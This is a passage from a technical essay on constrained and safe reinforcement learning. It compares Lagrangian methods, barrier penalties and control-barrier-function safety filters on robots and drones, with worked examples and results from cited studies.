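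In the simplified model, adding a proportional term of 0.05 times the current excess damps the cycle. The cost falls from 45 to about 19, rises to about 26, and then settles at 25. The penalty is now strongest when the cost is furthest above the limit, and it weakens as the cost falls.

The proportional term can't replace the sum. On its own, it would give λ = 0.05 × 20 = 1 at a cost of 45. That is the multiplier that holds the cost steady, so the cost would stay 20 units above the limit. If the proportional term's weight is above 1, each correction in the model overshoots by more than the error it was meant to fix, and the swings grow.

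The starting value of the multiplier λ also affects early training. Ji and colleagues started PPO-Lagrangian at λ = 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035. If each update moves λ by about the learning rate, λ takes roughly 30 updates, or 600 episodes, to reach 1. Until then the cost hardly affects what the policy learns. A higher starting value makes early exploration safer but can stop the robot from learning the task.

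Measurements suggest that extra control terms help during training. PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training far above and far below the cost limit than CPO did. The version with Stooke and colleagues' extra terms was far above the limit less often than plain PPO-Lagrangian.

The final policies were not better, though. In Ji and colleagues' normalised results, the version with the extra terms finished above the cost limit in 11 of the 20 level-1 navigation tasks, compared with 6 for plain PPO-Lagrangian. In the car's Goal task, its cost was 61.7 and its reward only 1.0, so it visited hazards slightly more often than unrestricted PPO and hardly ever reached a goal. Each figure comes from only ten evaluation runs, and every task used the same settings for the control terms. The results suggest that damping the multiplier doesn't remove the need for tuning. Other methods, such as *IPO*, replace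 the multiplier with a barrier on expected cost.

### What an average cost can hide

A policy's average cost can meet the limit even when its behaviour changes a great deal. In the simplified model, the cost swings between 5 and 45 but averages 25 over a full cycle. Ray and colleagues recommend judging training by its cost rate, the total cost divided by the number of steps. By that measure, the oscillating run is as safe as one with a steady cost of 25. They acknowledge this weakness and consider the oscillating run clearly worse, but argue that the cost rate is still a good measure overall because a lower rate means fewer unsafe events.

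The same problem occurs within an episode. A car that clips the edges of 25 hazards for one step each has the same cost as a car that parks in the middle of one hazard for 25 steps. This might not matter if the hazard stood for a wet patch of floor, but if it stood for a fire, one long stay would be far worse than 25 brief contacts, and a benchmark that reports only total cost would not show the difference.

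Good episodes can also offset bad ones, as with the two cars that had the same expected cost, so the average doesn't show which situations are dangerous. Because the layout changes with every episode, a policy might be safe whenever there is a clear path to the goal and drive straight through the hazards whenever there isn't. Similarly, a limit on the average harmfulness of a language model's answers allows harmful answers in some situations if its other answers are harmless enough.

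Ray and colleagues' rules for comparing agents also create a discontinuity, because any agent that satisfies the limit ranks above any agent that doesn't, whatever their rewards. The level-1 PPO-Lagrangian car, with a reward of 14.6, ranks above the TRPO-Lagrangian car, with a reward of 27.5, because the TRPO-Lagrangian car exceeded the limit by 2.3 steps in 1,000. Ray and colleagues allow for noise when they compare average scores across tasks, but a researcher choosing between single training runs has the same reason as the agent to prefer a policy that stays just under the limit.

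### Setting the limit to zero

A cost limit of 25 is the wrong requirement if a hazard stands for something that must never happen. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) set the limit to zero and also measured the share of episodes with no violations, which an average cost does not show.

When the cost limit is zero, the multiplier in the Lagrangian method can rise but never fall, because costs are never negative and so can never be below the limit. The same thing happened to the learning algorithms in the Brussels heating study. The policy may be unsafe for much of its training if the multiplier starts too low, and the method cannot lower a multiplier that has climbed too high.

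CPO has a different weakness. When a policy is over the limit, CPO ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as it can. Suppose the goal lies beyond a gap between two hazards, and the car sometimes clips one of them on the way. The quickest way to reduce the cost is to stop driving towards the gap. The car then gets less practice at steering through it, even though careful driving would incur no cost. Wagner and colleagues construct a small example in which the policy is certain never to learn to use the safe route to the reward.

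Their own algorithm, SB-TRPO, requires only part of the possible cost reduction at each update:

1. It finds the step that would reduce the cost most, within a limit on how far the policy may change.
2. It finds the step of the same maximum size that would increase the reward most.
3. It combines the two, using just enough of the cost-reducing step to achieve a fixed share of the largest possible reduction. In the experiments, the share was 75%.

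For example, suppose the cost-reducing step would cut the cost by 4, the reward-increasing step would raise the cost by 1, and the update must cut the cost by 3. Mixing 80% of the first step with 20% of the second achieves this, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3. The car can therefore keep driving towards the gap while learning to steer through it. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, an exact version of this update converges to the lowest possible cost and the best reward available at that cost.

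The table shows their results for the car in the level-2 Goal task, where every method aimed for zero cost. CUP improves the policy and then projects it back towards the permitted set. The last column is the average cost divided by the share of episodes with a violation, which gives a rough idea of how bad the unsafe episodes were.

| Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Episodes without violation | Approximate cost per unsafe episode |
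| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB-TRPO | 2.1 | 18 | 66% | 53 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.6 | 54 | 45% | 98 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.29 | 16 | 75% | 64 |
| CPO | −0.89 | 13 | 82% | 72 |
| CUP | 6.1 | 110 | 15% | 129 |

None of these methods came close to eliminating violations, although they were designed to. SB-TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO would all have satisfied the usual cost limit of 25, but only because episodes without violations offset the rest. Between 18% and 34% of their episodes contained a violation, and those episodes had an average cost of more than 50.

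The safest policies also made the least progress on the task. In the Goal task, a robot earns reward for getting closer to the goal and loses it for moving away, so a car that stands still scores zero. CPO's negative score means that its car tended to end up farther from the goal than it started. The robot can leave the area where the hazards are, so driving away is probably an easy way to stay safe.

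SB-TRPO's car made only a little progress. With Safety Gym's default rewards, reaching a goal two metres away adds nearly 3 points, so the car's reward of 2.1 is equivalent to less than one such goal per episode. Unrestricted PPO scored 31.6 on this task in Ji and colleagues' experiments, about 15 times as much.

Results were much better on easier tasks. In the Circle task, the car trained with SB-TRPO completed 99% of episodes without a violation and earned a reward of 7.5. The car trained with CPO was equally safe but earned only 0.96. TRPO-Lagrangian's car earned 13 but completed only 81% of episodes safely. In the Hopper task, which gives a one-legged robot a speed limit, SB-TRPO and CPO both avoided violations in nearly every episode and earned similar rewards.

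Wagner and colleagues suggest that sparse cost signals and noisy gradients cause many of the remaining violations, since all the methods share these problems. Random actions probably contribute as well, because the results are averages over the last 50 training episodes, when the policies' actions still included normally distributed noise. As on the track, no position near a hazard is completely safe under such noise. Testing the policies without it would show how many violations come from the policies themselves.

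They also raised the limit for the other methods from 0 to 15. In the Circle and speed tasks, the policies became much less safe, in line with the new limit, but did not earn substantially more reward. In the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly and safety fell. The theorem explains why a policy should use its budget when doing so earns reward, but these policies used it even when it earned them little. The Lagrangian method allows this because the multiplier can fall to zero once the cost is below the limit, and training then penalizes a policy that incurs 14 units of cost no more than one that incurs 2.

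## Do smooth barrier functions solve the problem?

A barrier function penalises the agent before it reaches the limit, which removes the jump in reward and gives a learning algorithm a slope to follow. But the agent still earns more by going closer, so the best policy lies near the limit, at a distance that depends on the designer's settings.

### The logarithmic barrier on the track

On the track from earlier, the car earns one point per metre and the limit is at 1 metre. Without wheel slip, a logarithmic barrier gives the return

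J(x) = x + (1/t)·ln(1 − x).

The slope is 1 − 1/(t(1 − x)), where the 1 is the gain per metre and the other term is how fast the penalty grows. With t = 20, the penalty grows by 0.1 points per metre when the car is half a metre from the mark, by 1 at 5 centimetres and by 5 at 1 centimetre. Gain and penalty balance at

x = 1 − 1/t,

which is 0.95 metres for t = 20 and 0.98 metres for t = 50. Under a step penalty, the car without slip stopped at the mark itself.

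The distance also depends on the reward. If the car earned k points per metre, it would stop 1/(kt) metres short, so with k = 5 and t = 20 it would stop 1 centimetre from the mark. The barrier therefore leaves a smaller margin when approaching the limit earns more.

The car gives up 1/t points by stopping early. *IPO* generalizes this result to policies with m constraints, which lose at most m/t. The proof assumes that any point with zero slope is optimal, which is true of convex problems but not of neural-network policies in general.

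### When noise carries the car over the limit

The logarithm is undefined past the mark. If the slip has a maximum size, the car can aim far enough short of the mark that it never crosses it. Suppose the slip is equally likely to be anything from 5 centimetres short to 5 centimetres long. With t = 20, the best aim is 0.934 metres, and even the worst run stops 1.6 centimetres before the mark. But with normally distributed slip, the expected penalty is infinite wherever the car aims, so no position is better than any other.

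The usual repair is a relaxed barrier, which Kim, Lee and Park (2024), in *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards*, adapt from a 2006 paper by Hauser and Saccon on planning trajectories. Let z be the distance to the limit. The relaxed barrier is −ln z until z falls to a small value h, and a quadratic from there on. To join without a jump or a kink, the quadratic has to match the logarithm's value (−ln h), slope (−1/h) and curvature (1/h²) at z = h. Only one quadratic does so:

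−ln h − (z − h)/h + (z − h)²/(2h²).

At the limit, the penalty is 1.5 − ln h instead of infinity, and it grows at a rate of 2/h. This rate keeps increasing past the limit, so a car that has crossed can always reduce its penalty by moving back toward the limit.

With t = 20, h = 2 centimetres and a normally distributed slip of 5 centimetres, the best aim is 0.908 metres. About 3% of runs then end past the mark, compared with 0.15% for the 10-point step penalty and 10% for the hinge with a weight of 10.

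A finite penalty can also be too weak. If h is greater than 1/t, the balance point without slip moves to h(2 − th) from the mark. For t = 20, the balance point is at the mark when h = 10 centimetres and 40 centimetres past it when h = 20 centimetres. A designer who widens the quadratic part to make training gentler may therefore put the best policy over the limit.

*Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* uses a cruder repair. Its constraints are inequalities that the estimated values of actions must satisfy. Each training update uses only a sample of states and actions, so it can push the estimates for others over the limit. Past the limit, the method replaces the logarithm with a straight line with a slope of 1,000. The two pieces do not meet, so the penalty jumps at the limit, but this does not affect the updates because the algorithm uses only the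 slope.

### A barrier on the average cost

The barrier function on the track applies to the car's position, while the one in *IPO* applies to the policy's expected total cost. The policy gradient is then the reward gradient minus the cost gradient multiplied by a weight of 1/(t × the unused budget). With a cost limit of 25 and t = 20, this weight is 0.005 when the expected cost is 15, 0.05 when it is 24 and 1 when it is 24.95.

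This weight plays the same role as a Lagrange multiplier but depends only on the current gap, so the barrier avoids one cause of the swings in the earlier thermostat example.

A barrier on expected cost does not smooth the cost of any single time step. If that cost is all-or-nothing, the car's penalty still jumps at the hazard's edge, and the barrier only determines the size of the jump.

In 2019, Liu and colleagues tested their method on three simulated robot tasks and a grid world, with ten training runs for each. In one task, a robot collected apples while avoiding bombs. The method earned more reward than CPO, with a lower constraint cost. It also varied less during training than a method with a Lagrange multiplier, which sometimes finished over the constraint limit.

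The most informative test loosened the limit in the apple task to an average of one bomb per episode. An untrained policy collected only about 0.8 bombs per episode, so the limit hardly mattered, and both methods earned about as much as their unrestricted versions. CPO's policy rose to about one bomb per episode, while the barrier policy fell to about 0.25. This fits the formula, because the weight on the cost is small but never zero when most of the budget is unused. If bombs earn nothing, even a slight penalty discourages collecting them. The policies in the previous section, by contrast, used a looser budget even when doing so earned them little.

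The tests compared whole algorithms, so they did not isolate the effect of smoothness. The logarithm is also undefined above the limit, which is a problem at the start of training. In the apple task, an untrained policy collects eight times the usual limit of 0.1 bombs.

### Eleven constraints on legged robots

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) solved this starting problem with a moving limit. They trained six kinds of four-legged robot and one two-legged robot, weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms, with three reward terms and eleven constraints. Six constraints had all-or-nothing costs for events such as a joint leaving its permitted range or the body touching the ground. The other five limited averages, such as how fast the feet slid.

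The temporary limit at each update is the larger of d and J + αd, where d is the real limit and J is the policy's current cost. With d = 0.025, α = 0.02 and a current cost of 0.3, the temporary limit is 0.3005. The policy is always just inside the temporary limit, and the barrier pushes the cost down. The temporary limit falls with the cost until it reaches the real limit.

While the policy is over the real limit, the formula always sets the temporary limit αd away from it, so each update starts with a weight of 1/(tαd) on the cost. Outside the real limit, the barrier therefore acts like a hinge penalty with a fixed weight. If tα is too large, this weight is below the Lagrange multiplier, and the policy can settle at a point that violates the constraint. Kim, Oh and colleagues varied t and α, and two of their constraints show this pattern. "Unwanted body motion" is movement in directions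 outside the speed command.

| t | α | t × α | Joint position cost (limit 0.025) | Unwanted body motion (limit 0.35) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.015 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.015 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.023 | 0.45 |

The policy broke the body-motion limit only in the two settings with tα = 20, and by almost the same amount in both. The joint position cost stayed within its limit in every setting but moved closer to it as t rose, as it had on the track. The large margins at t = 10 made the robot follow its speed commands less well.

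They also compared the barrier with P3O, an algorithm that applies a hinge penalty to the expected cost. P3O's policy ended at or near several limits, with a joint position cost of 0.025 and unwanted body motion of 0.35. The barrier policy stayed inside all of them and earned slightly more reward, −0.242 against −0.271. It also scored higher for crossing difficult terrain, 0.81 against 0.78, but that gap is smaller than the variation in the scores. A hinge penalty changes slope at the limit but does not jump, so the experiment does not compare a barrier with a discontinuous penalty. Both methods also used the same all-or-nothing costs.

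A real robot walked outdoors for about 25 minutes with costs of 0.007 for joint position, 0.001 for speed and 0.002 for torque, each below the limit of 0.025.

### Rewarding policies for staying inside

In Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the penalty also acts on expected cost but needs no special treatment outside the limit. It uses a function called CELU. If y is the expected cost minus the limit, the penalty is

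y when y ≥ 0, and α(exp(y/α) − 1) when y < 0,

multiplied by a weight w. Past the limit, this is a hinge. Inside the limit, the penalty is negative, so the policy earns a small bonus for staying further in. The bonus can never exceed wα, and the slope is the same on both sides of the limit, so the kink disappears. As α shrinks, the function approaches an ordinary hinge.

On the track without slip, the best position under this penalty is 1 − α·ln(w). With w = 10 and α = 5 centimetres, the car stops at 0.885 metres. With a hinge penalty of the same weight, it would stop at exactly 1 metre.

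This result contradicts the paper's theorem that any weight at or above the Lagrange multiplier gives the same solutions as the constrained problem. The multiplier on the track is 1, so w = 10 should put the car at the mark. The proof relies on an inequality that fails just inside the limit when w exceeds the multiplier. The method is still usable, but unlike an exact penalty, it makes the policy more cautious as the weight rises.

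Hazra and colleagues tested their algorithm on three sets of benchmark tasks with a cost limit of 25. They report that in the speed tasks it earned higher returns within the limit than IPO or P3O, and they attribute those methods' lower returns to sharp changes in gradient near the limit. They also describe both methods as penalising a policy only after a violation, which is true of P3O's hinge but not of IPO's logarithm, which acts only before a violation.

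The experiments used a different α for each set of tasks, which complicates the comparison. With α = 0.5, the simulated HalfCheetah and Humanoid robots kept to their speed limits. With α = 0.1, they earned more reward but often broke the limits. Policies also broke the limit often in the Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, which used α = 0.1. None of these tests replaced the smooth penalty with a step.

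### Barrier rewards on the HOUND robots

Kim, Lee and Park apply the relaxed barrier at every time step, as part of the reward. The barriers guide how their 45-kilogram, four-legged robot, HOUND, moves, including its gait, body height and joint speeds. For walking on four legs, for example, each end of the body should stay between 52 and 66 centimetres above the ground, with h = 4 centimetres. Compared with the middle of this range, the reward is 0.14 lower at 52 centimetres, 0.24 lower at 50 and 1.1 lower at 40.

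Penalties like these could give the robot an incentive to end the episode, as in the pendulum task described earlier. An episode ends if any part of the robot other than its feet or calves touches something, and the robot then receives a termination penalty.

To prevent this, the researchers trained two value networks (critics), one for the barrier rewards and one for the other rewards, which include the termination penalty. The algorithm uses each critic to estimate how much better or worse an action was than expected. It rescales the two sets of estimates to a similar size before adding them, so very large barrier penalties cannot make the termination penalty negligible. The researchers also calculated the other rewards by multiplying a task score by an exponential factor instead of subtracting penalties from it. This keeps those rewards positive before any termination penalty, which makes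 surviving worthwhile.

The rescaling caps the incentive to quit but doesn't remove it, since the barrier rewards alone may still favour a short episode. Kim, Lee and Park did not report a test with a single critic, so it is unclear how much using multiple critics contributes.

The trained robots climbed a 58-centimetre step in all five attempts and, with a newer model, a 67-centimetre step in all five. HOUND also galloped at 4.67 metres per second and ran on two legs at 3.6. In simulation, a baseline without barriers learned more slowly. On high steps, its foot movements became unstable and it eventually stopped moving. But the baseline also lacked the preset gait, so the comparison tests the whole design rather than the smoothness of the penalty.

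### A bounded barrier against a step

*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison of a gradual penalty with a step. Panchal and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk without jerky movements. Their method, DeCap, extends Constraints as Terminations (CaT), in which a violation removes a fraction δ of the robot's later reward. In DeCap, δ starts to rise before the robot reaches the limit.

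Let c be the measured quantity divided by its limit. The penalty begins at c = 0.7. Between there and the limit, the method calculates u = (c − 0.7)/0.3, which runs from 0 to 1, and sets

δ = p·(1 − (1 − u)^κ),

where p is the largest fraction the robot can lose without breaking the limit. The formula comes from passing the logarithmic barrier through a function that levels off at 1, so the penalty stays finite. Past the limit, δ continues upward from p in proportion to the violation, up to a maximum of 1.

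For example, the limit on upper-body joint acceleration is 20 radians per second squared, with p = 0.5 and κ = 2. The robot loses none of its later reward at 14, 37.5% at 17 and 50% at 20. The researchers also trained a version without the early penalty, in which δ is zero up to 20 and then jumps to 0.5. The table shows averages over three training runs in simulation, where lower figures mean smoother or more efficient movement.

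| Measure | Upper body: step | Upper body: barrier | Lower body: step | Lower body: barrier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in commands (rad/s) | 0.83 | 0.65 | 5.99 | 5.02 |
| Joint acceleration (rad/s²) | 4.00 | 3.80 | 17.13 | 14.13 |
| Joint speed (rad/s) | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Energy use | 0.20 | 0.12 | 7.05 | 6.90 |

Every measure improved with the barrier, though some gains, including those for upper-body commands and acceleration, were within the variation between results. Panchal and colleagues did not report how often the step version broke its limits.

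The barrier also starts at 70% of the limit and the step at 100%, so the improvement could come from the earlier start rather than the smooth shape. A step at, say, 80% of the limit would have separated the two explanations. The researchers did vary the barrier's settings, and those tests provide some evidence.

| Barrier begins at | κ | Time over upper-body acceleration limit | Average speed error (m/s) |
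| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% of limit | 2 | 0.16% | 0.30 |
| 70% of limit | 2 | 0.10% | 0.30 |
| 70% of limit | 3 | 0.05% | 0.35 |
| 70% of limit | 6 | 0.06% | 0.38 |
| 50% of limit | 2 | 3.50% | 0.40 |

With κ = 6, the penalty reaches 91% of p at 80% of the limit, compared with 56% for κ = 2. The κ = 6 penalty is therefore close to a step placed a little above 70% of the limit. The robot broke the limit less often with it than with the gentler penalty, but followed speed commands less accurately. This suggests that the early start causes much of the reduction in violations, while the gradual rise helps the robot do its task. Starting at 50% was too early and made both results worse, because the robot often incurred the penalty during normal movement and training collapsed.

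DeCap also did much better than CaT and a logarithmic barrier, but those comparisons were less evenly matched. CaT applied the looser lower-body limits to the whole body, which allowed the arms to accelerate at up to 600 radians per second squared instead of 20. Even DeCap's step version had upper-body command changes about half as large as CaT's (0.83 versus 1.63), so the separate limits for the upper and lower body probably account for most of the gain.

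### A cost that levels off inside obstacles

Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, trained a drone to fly between cylindrical obstacles, using gradients calculated through the simulator. A step cost would give this method no gradient. Their cost instead falls gradually outside the obstacle, from nearly 1 at the surface to 0.35 at 26 centimetres away. Inside the obstacle, it rises towards a maximum of 2.

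The maximum steadies the Lagrange multiplier. Each update changes the multiplier by 0.05 times the difference between the cost and its limit of 0.35. Because the cost stays between 0 and 2, one update can raise the multiplier by at most 0.083 and lower it by at most 0.018. If the cost has no maximum, a deep collision can raise the multiplier far more than a safe flight can lower it. When Tan and colleagues tried such a cost, the multiplier grew throughout training, but it settled with the bounded cost.

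The cost for a whole flight is a smooth approximation of its worst moment, so a long safe stretch does not fully offset a collision. But the approximation is loose, so a drone that stays 26 centimetres away throughout the flight reaches the same limit as one that comes within 11 centimetres for a single step and otherwise keeps well clear.

The drone reached its goal in all 10,240 test flights and collided in 0.44% of them. For comparison, the researchers trained other drones with a fixed weight on the same bounded cost.

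| Weight on the cost | Collisions | Reached goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4, fixed | 99.2% | 100% |
| 16, fixed | 8.7% | 67.9% |
| 32, fixed | 0.3% | 19.4% |
| Adjusted, settling at 2.29 | 0.4% | 100% |

A final weight of 2.29 worked better than a fixed weight of 4, probably because the drone trained with the fixed weight settled in a local optimum, like the car that began past the mark. That drone collided, and its average flying cost plus four times its average safety cost came to about 4.8 in the tests. The drone trained with the adjusted weight scored about 3.5 on the same measure, so a lower cost was achievable even with a weight of 4. A cost that levels off makes a local optimum more likely because its slope weakens deep inside an obstacle. The adjusted weight started at 8, which may have kept the drone out of this region early in training.

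An earlier method, with a fixed penalty and an unbounded cost, was safer in these tests. It never collided, always reached the goal and kept much further from the obstacles, though it followed its target speed less smoothly and accurately. When the researchers doubled the number of obstacles and moved them closer together, it reached the goal in only 58% of flights, compared with 99% for the new method. The distance it kept from obstacles made it safe in open rooms but suited narrow gaps poorly. Tan and colleagues did not test a step cost.

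### Objections and replies

Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, say that barrier rewards are simple to add and help exploration. They also list three weaknesses: results are sensitive to the weights, policies can be too cautious, and nothing guarantees safety.

A barrier seems to tolerate moderate errors in its settings, but the designer still has to find a workable range. Halving or doubling h made no noticeable difference to how well HOUND followed speed commands, and Kim, Oh and colleagues used one pair of values for t and α on all seven of their robots. But a tenfold change in either value could produce violations, and DeCap's training collapsed when the penalty began at 50% of the limit. Panchal and colleagues themselves name sensitivity to κ as a main limitation.

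A logarithmic barrier always keeps the best policy some distance inside the limit. The resulting loss is only 1/t on the track, but it can add up when there are many constraints. Hauser and Saccon address this in trajectory planning by reducing the barrier's weight and the width h in stages, so that the solution approaches the constrained one. Kim, Lee and Park kept both constant because they wanted to guide the robot's style rather than enforce strict limits.

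More seriously, barrier rewards don't guarantee that an agent stays within its limits. Kushwaha and Biron point out that violations can still occur, particularly early in training or when conditions change. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) partly addresses this. It uses a logarithmic barrier on expected cost and starts from a policy inside the limits, so that training approaches the solution from within them. It also proves that any policy where the barrier's slope is zero is close to optimal, so it doesn't rely on the assumption in *IPO* that such a policy must be the best one.

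This only works if no update jumps over the limit. With t = 20, the slope at 0.5 metres is 0.9, so an update that adds the slope to the car's position would take it to 1.4 metres. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore adjusts the size of each step to restrict how much the constraints can grow. The algorithm also has to estimate the unused budget from noisy runs. If the true figure is 1, an estimate of 0.5 makes the barrier push twice as hard as it should, and an estimate of 2 makes it push half as hard.

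Even then, the guarantee covers a policy's average cost, not the cost of each run, and it holds only if the starting policy is safe. To prevent individual violations, a designer can add a component that checks each action as the robot operates. This component often uses a related tool, the control barrier function.

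## Why can a safety filter leave a robot stuck at the boundary?

A safety filter enforces a limit separately from the reward. It checks each action that a controller proposes and replaces a dangerous one with the closest permitted action. This keeps the robot within the limit even if its policy would not. But the filter corrects one action at a time and doesn't plan a route, so it can turn a command to drive through an obstacle into a command to stand still in front of it.

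### The closest permitted action

Consider a point robot that can move in any direction and whose action u is its velocity. Let h be its distance in metres from the obstacle's surface, which is −g in the notation used earlier for the hazard. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh.

With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 1 metre away, at up to 0.1 metres per second from 10 centimetres away, and not at all once it touches the surface, so h can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative.

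In general, h can be any smooth function that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its boundary. It is a control barrier function if, at every safe point, some available action satisfies the condition. Any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 can replace αh, but the linear form is common. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses it in its filters. A control barrier function restricts the action and adds nothing to the reward, unlike the barriers in the previous section.

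If the controller proposes u₀, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇h·u ≥ −αh,

where ∇h points straight away from the obstacle. This is a quadratic program, meaning that the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear. With a single constraint, the solution is a simple formula. If the proposed approach speed is at most αh, the action stays as it is. Otherwise, the filter cuts the approach speed to αh and keeps the sideways part. For example, suppose a robot ten centimetres from the surface proposes to move at 2 metres per second towards the obstacle and 0.5 sideways. It actually moves at 0.1 towards the obstacle and 0.5 sideways.

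### A goal directly behind a round obstacle

Suppose the obstacle has a radius of 1 metre and its centre is 3 metres from the goal. The robot starts on the far side of the obstacle, 6 metres from the goal and exactly in line with the goal and the obstacle's centre. Its controller drives it straight towards the goal, at 1 metre per second for each metre that remains.

At the start, the controller proposes 6 metres per second, and the filter allows 2 because the robot is 2 metres from the surface. The gap shrinks to 74 centimetres after one second, 10 centimetres after three and 1.3 centimetres after five. At the surface, the controller would still propose 4 metres per second, but all of it is inward, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops.

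Suppose the robot touches the surface one degree away from that line. The proposed velocity has a sideways part of about 5 centimetres per second, which the filter does not change. This motion carries the robot further from the line, where the sideways part is larger. After about 1.6 seconds the robot reaches the side of the obstacle and soon continues to the goal.

The stopping point is therefore a saddle point, which attracts a robot that approaches exactly on the line but repels nearby paths along the surface. It is mostly harmless because a little wheel slip is enough to free the robot.

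### When the stopping point attracts

A stopping point can also trap robots that start well away from the line. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed that this happens even with a linear system and one convex obstacle. In their example, the goal is at (0, 0), and the obstacle has a radius of 1.5 and its centre at (0, 3). The controller tries to reduce

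V = 3x₁² + ½x₂²,

a control Lyapunov function, which is a measure of distance from the goal that some available action can always reduce. The steepest way down is the velocity (−6x₁, −x₂), so the controller corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as vertical ones.

Suppose the robot follows that velocity, subject to the filter. At the top of the obstacle, (0, 4.5), the proposed motion points straight down and the filter cancels it. If something pushes the robot 10 centimetres to the right, the surface there slopes down to the right, and the downward part of the proposed motion moves the robot right at about 0.3 metres per second. But the sideways correction moves it left at 0.6 metres per second, so it returns to the top.

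The robot returns to the top from anywhere within 66 degrees on either side. At 66 degrees, two more stopping points repel it. V is 10.1 at the top and 12.2 at these two points, so to get round the obstacle the robot would first have to move away from the goal, as measured by V. The trap disappears if the sideways correction is at most three times as strong as the vertical one. With equal strengths, the stopping point behind a round obstacle always repels.

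Reis and colleagues give a general condition for this kind of robot. The point attracts nearby trajectories if the obstacle's surface is flatter there than the curve of equal V that touches it. In the example, that curve bends as tightly as a circle of radius 0.75, while the obstacle's radius is 1.5. Their theorem states a stricter condition, that a certain matrix be positive in every direction. Their example doesn't meet it, because the matrix's value is 3 along the surface but −2 across it. The conclusion still holds because the proof only requires the matrix to be positive along the surface.

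Their controller differs slightly from a plain filter, though it has the same stopping points in this example. It minimises ‖u‖² + pw², where w is how far progress towards the goal may fall short of a required rate. The controller must satisfy the barrier condition but can relax the progress requirement, so when the two conflict the robot gives up progress. In Reis and colleagues' simulation, even a robot that started at (4, 4), well clear of the obstacle, never reached the goal.

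The proposed remedy lets the controller rotate V around the goal as the robot moves. Near the obstacle, an extra constraint keeps the steepest direction of V from lining up with the direction straight into the surface, so the robot always has some sideways motion. In simulation, every robot reached the goal. The curves of equal V must not be circles around the goal, because rotating them would leave V unchanged.

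### What a better program can and cannot remove

Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) point out in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* that Reis and colleagues assumed, without proof, that their enlarged program always has a solution. Tan and Dimarogonas also worked out where all the stopping points of the original program can lie, including for robots whose controls can't push in every direction.

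Some of these points are far from any obstacle. Suppose a robot drifts away from the goal at 1 metre per second for each metre of distance. The program reduces effort by allowing less progress than required, and with V = ½‖x‖² the robot comes to rest √(2/p) metres from the goal, which is 1 metre for p = 2 and 10 centimetres for p = 200.

Tan and Dimarogonas's modified program starts from a controller that already makes the required progress and finds the smallest change to it. This removes every stopping point inside the safe set except the goal, as well as stopping points on the boundary where the action has no immediate effect on h. The drifting robot now reaches the goal for any value of p. But when they placed an obstacle of radius 2 at (0, 4), a robot coming from directly above could still stop at (0, 6), and no choice of p prevents this.

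No smooth controller can bring the robot around the obstacle to the goal from every starting point. Some paths pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right. A smooth controller can't jump from one side to the other, so a robot starting somewhere in between passes on neither side. A controller that picks a side abruptly can avoid this, but it may then switch back and forth near the line where its choice changes.

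In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed filters that modify a given controller without a separate progress requirement. For a given safe set, these filters create stopping points only on the boundary, in the same places whichever barrier function and α the designer chooses. Changing α therefore alters how the robot approaches a stopping point but doesn't remove it.

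They also proved a counting rule for a single bounded obstacle in the plane. Leaving aside borderline cases, the number of stopping points k is odd, (k + 1)/2 of them are saddle points, and the other (k − 1)/2 attract the robot. There is therefore always at least one saddle point, but there may be no stopping point that attracts the robot. The first robot above had one saddle point, and the example with uneven corrections had two saddle points and one stopping point that attracts.

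A filter can cause worse behaviour with other shapes and systems. Mestres and colleagues constructed a case in which every point along a stretch of the boundary is a stopping point, for any linear controller that would reach the goal without the filter. In three dimensions, a filtered system can circle forever on the surface of a sphere. In two dimensions, a large enough α prevents such loops. With a flat boundary, the state of a filtered system can grow without bound. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which this happens and conditions under which the system reaches the goal safely.

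Since the actions the controller proposes help create the traps, a designer can tune it with the filter in place. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) adjust the controller, α, and the weights that define the "closest" action. They simulate runs from 512 random starts at a time and penalise distance from the goal, both during each run and at its end. They restrict each update so that the controller would still reach the goal without the filter.

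| Setting | Stopping points seen before tuning | After tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot inside a disc | two, one of which attracts | none |
| One round obstacle | one, which attracts | one, which repels |
| Five elliptical obstacles in a box | four, three of which attract | all repel |

After tuning, every simulated path reached the goal. The untuned controller with one round obstacle should also have had two saddle points, according to the counting rule, but simulated paths would rarely reveal them. The results show that tuning can remove traps, but Chen and colleagues did not prove that it always does. They tested only point robots in the plane with linear controllers.

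### Learning behind a filter

A neural policy could in principle learn to steer around obstacles even with a filter in place. The filter makes this harder because it hides differences between the actions the policy proposes.

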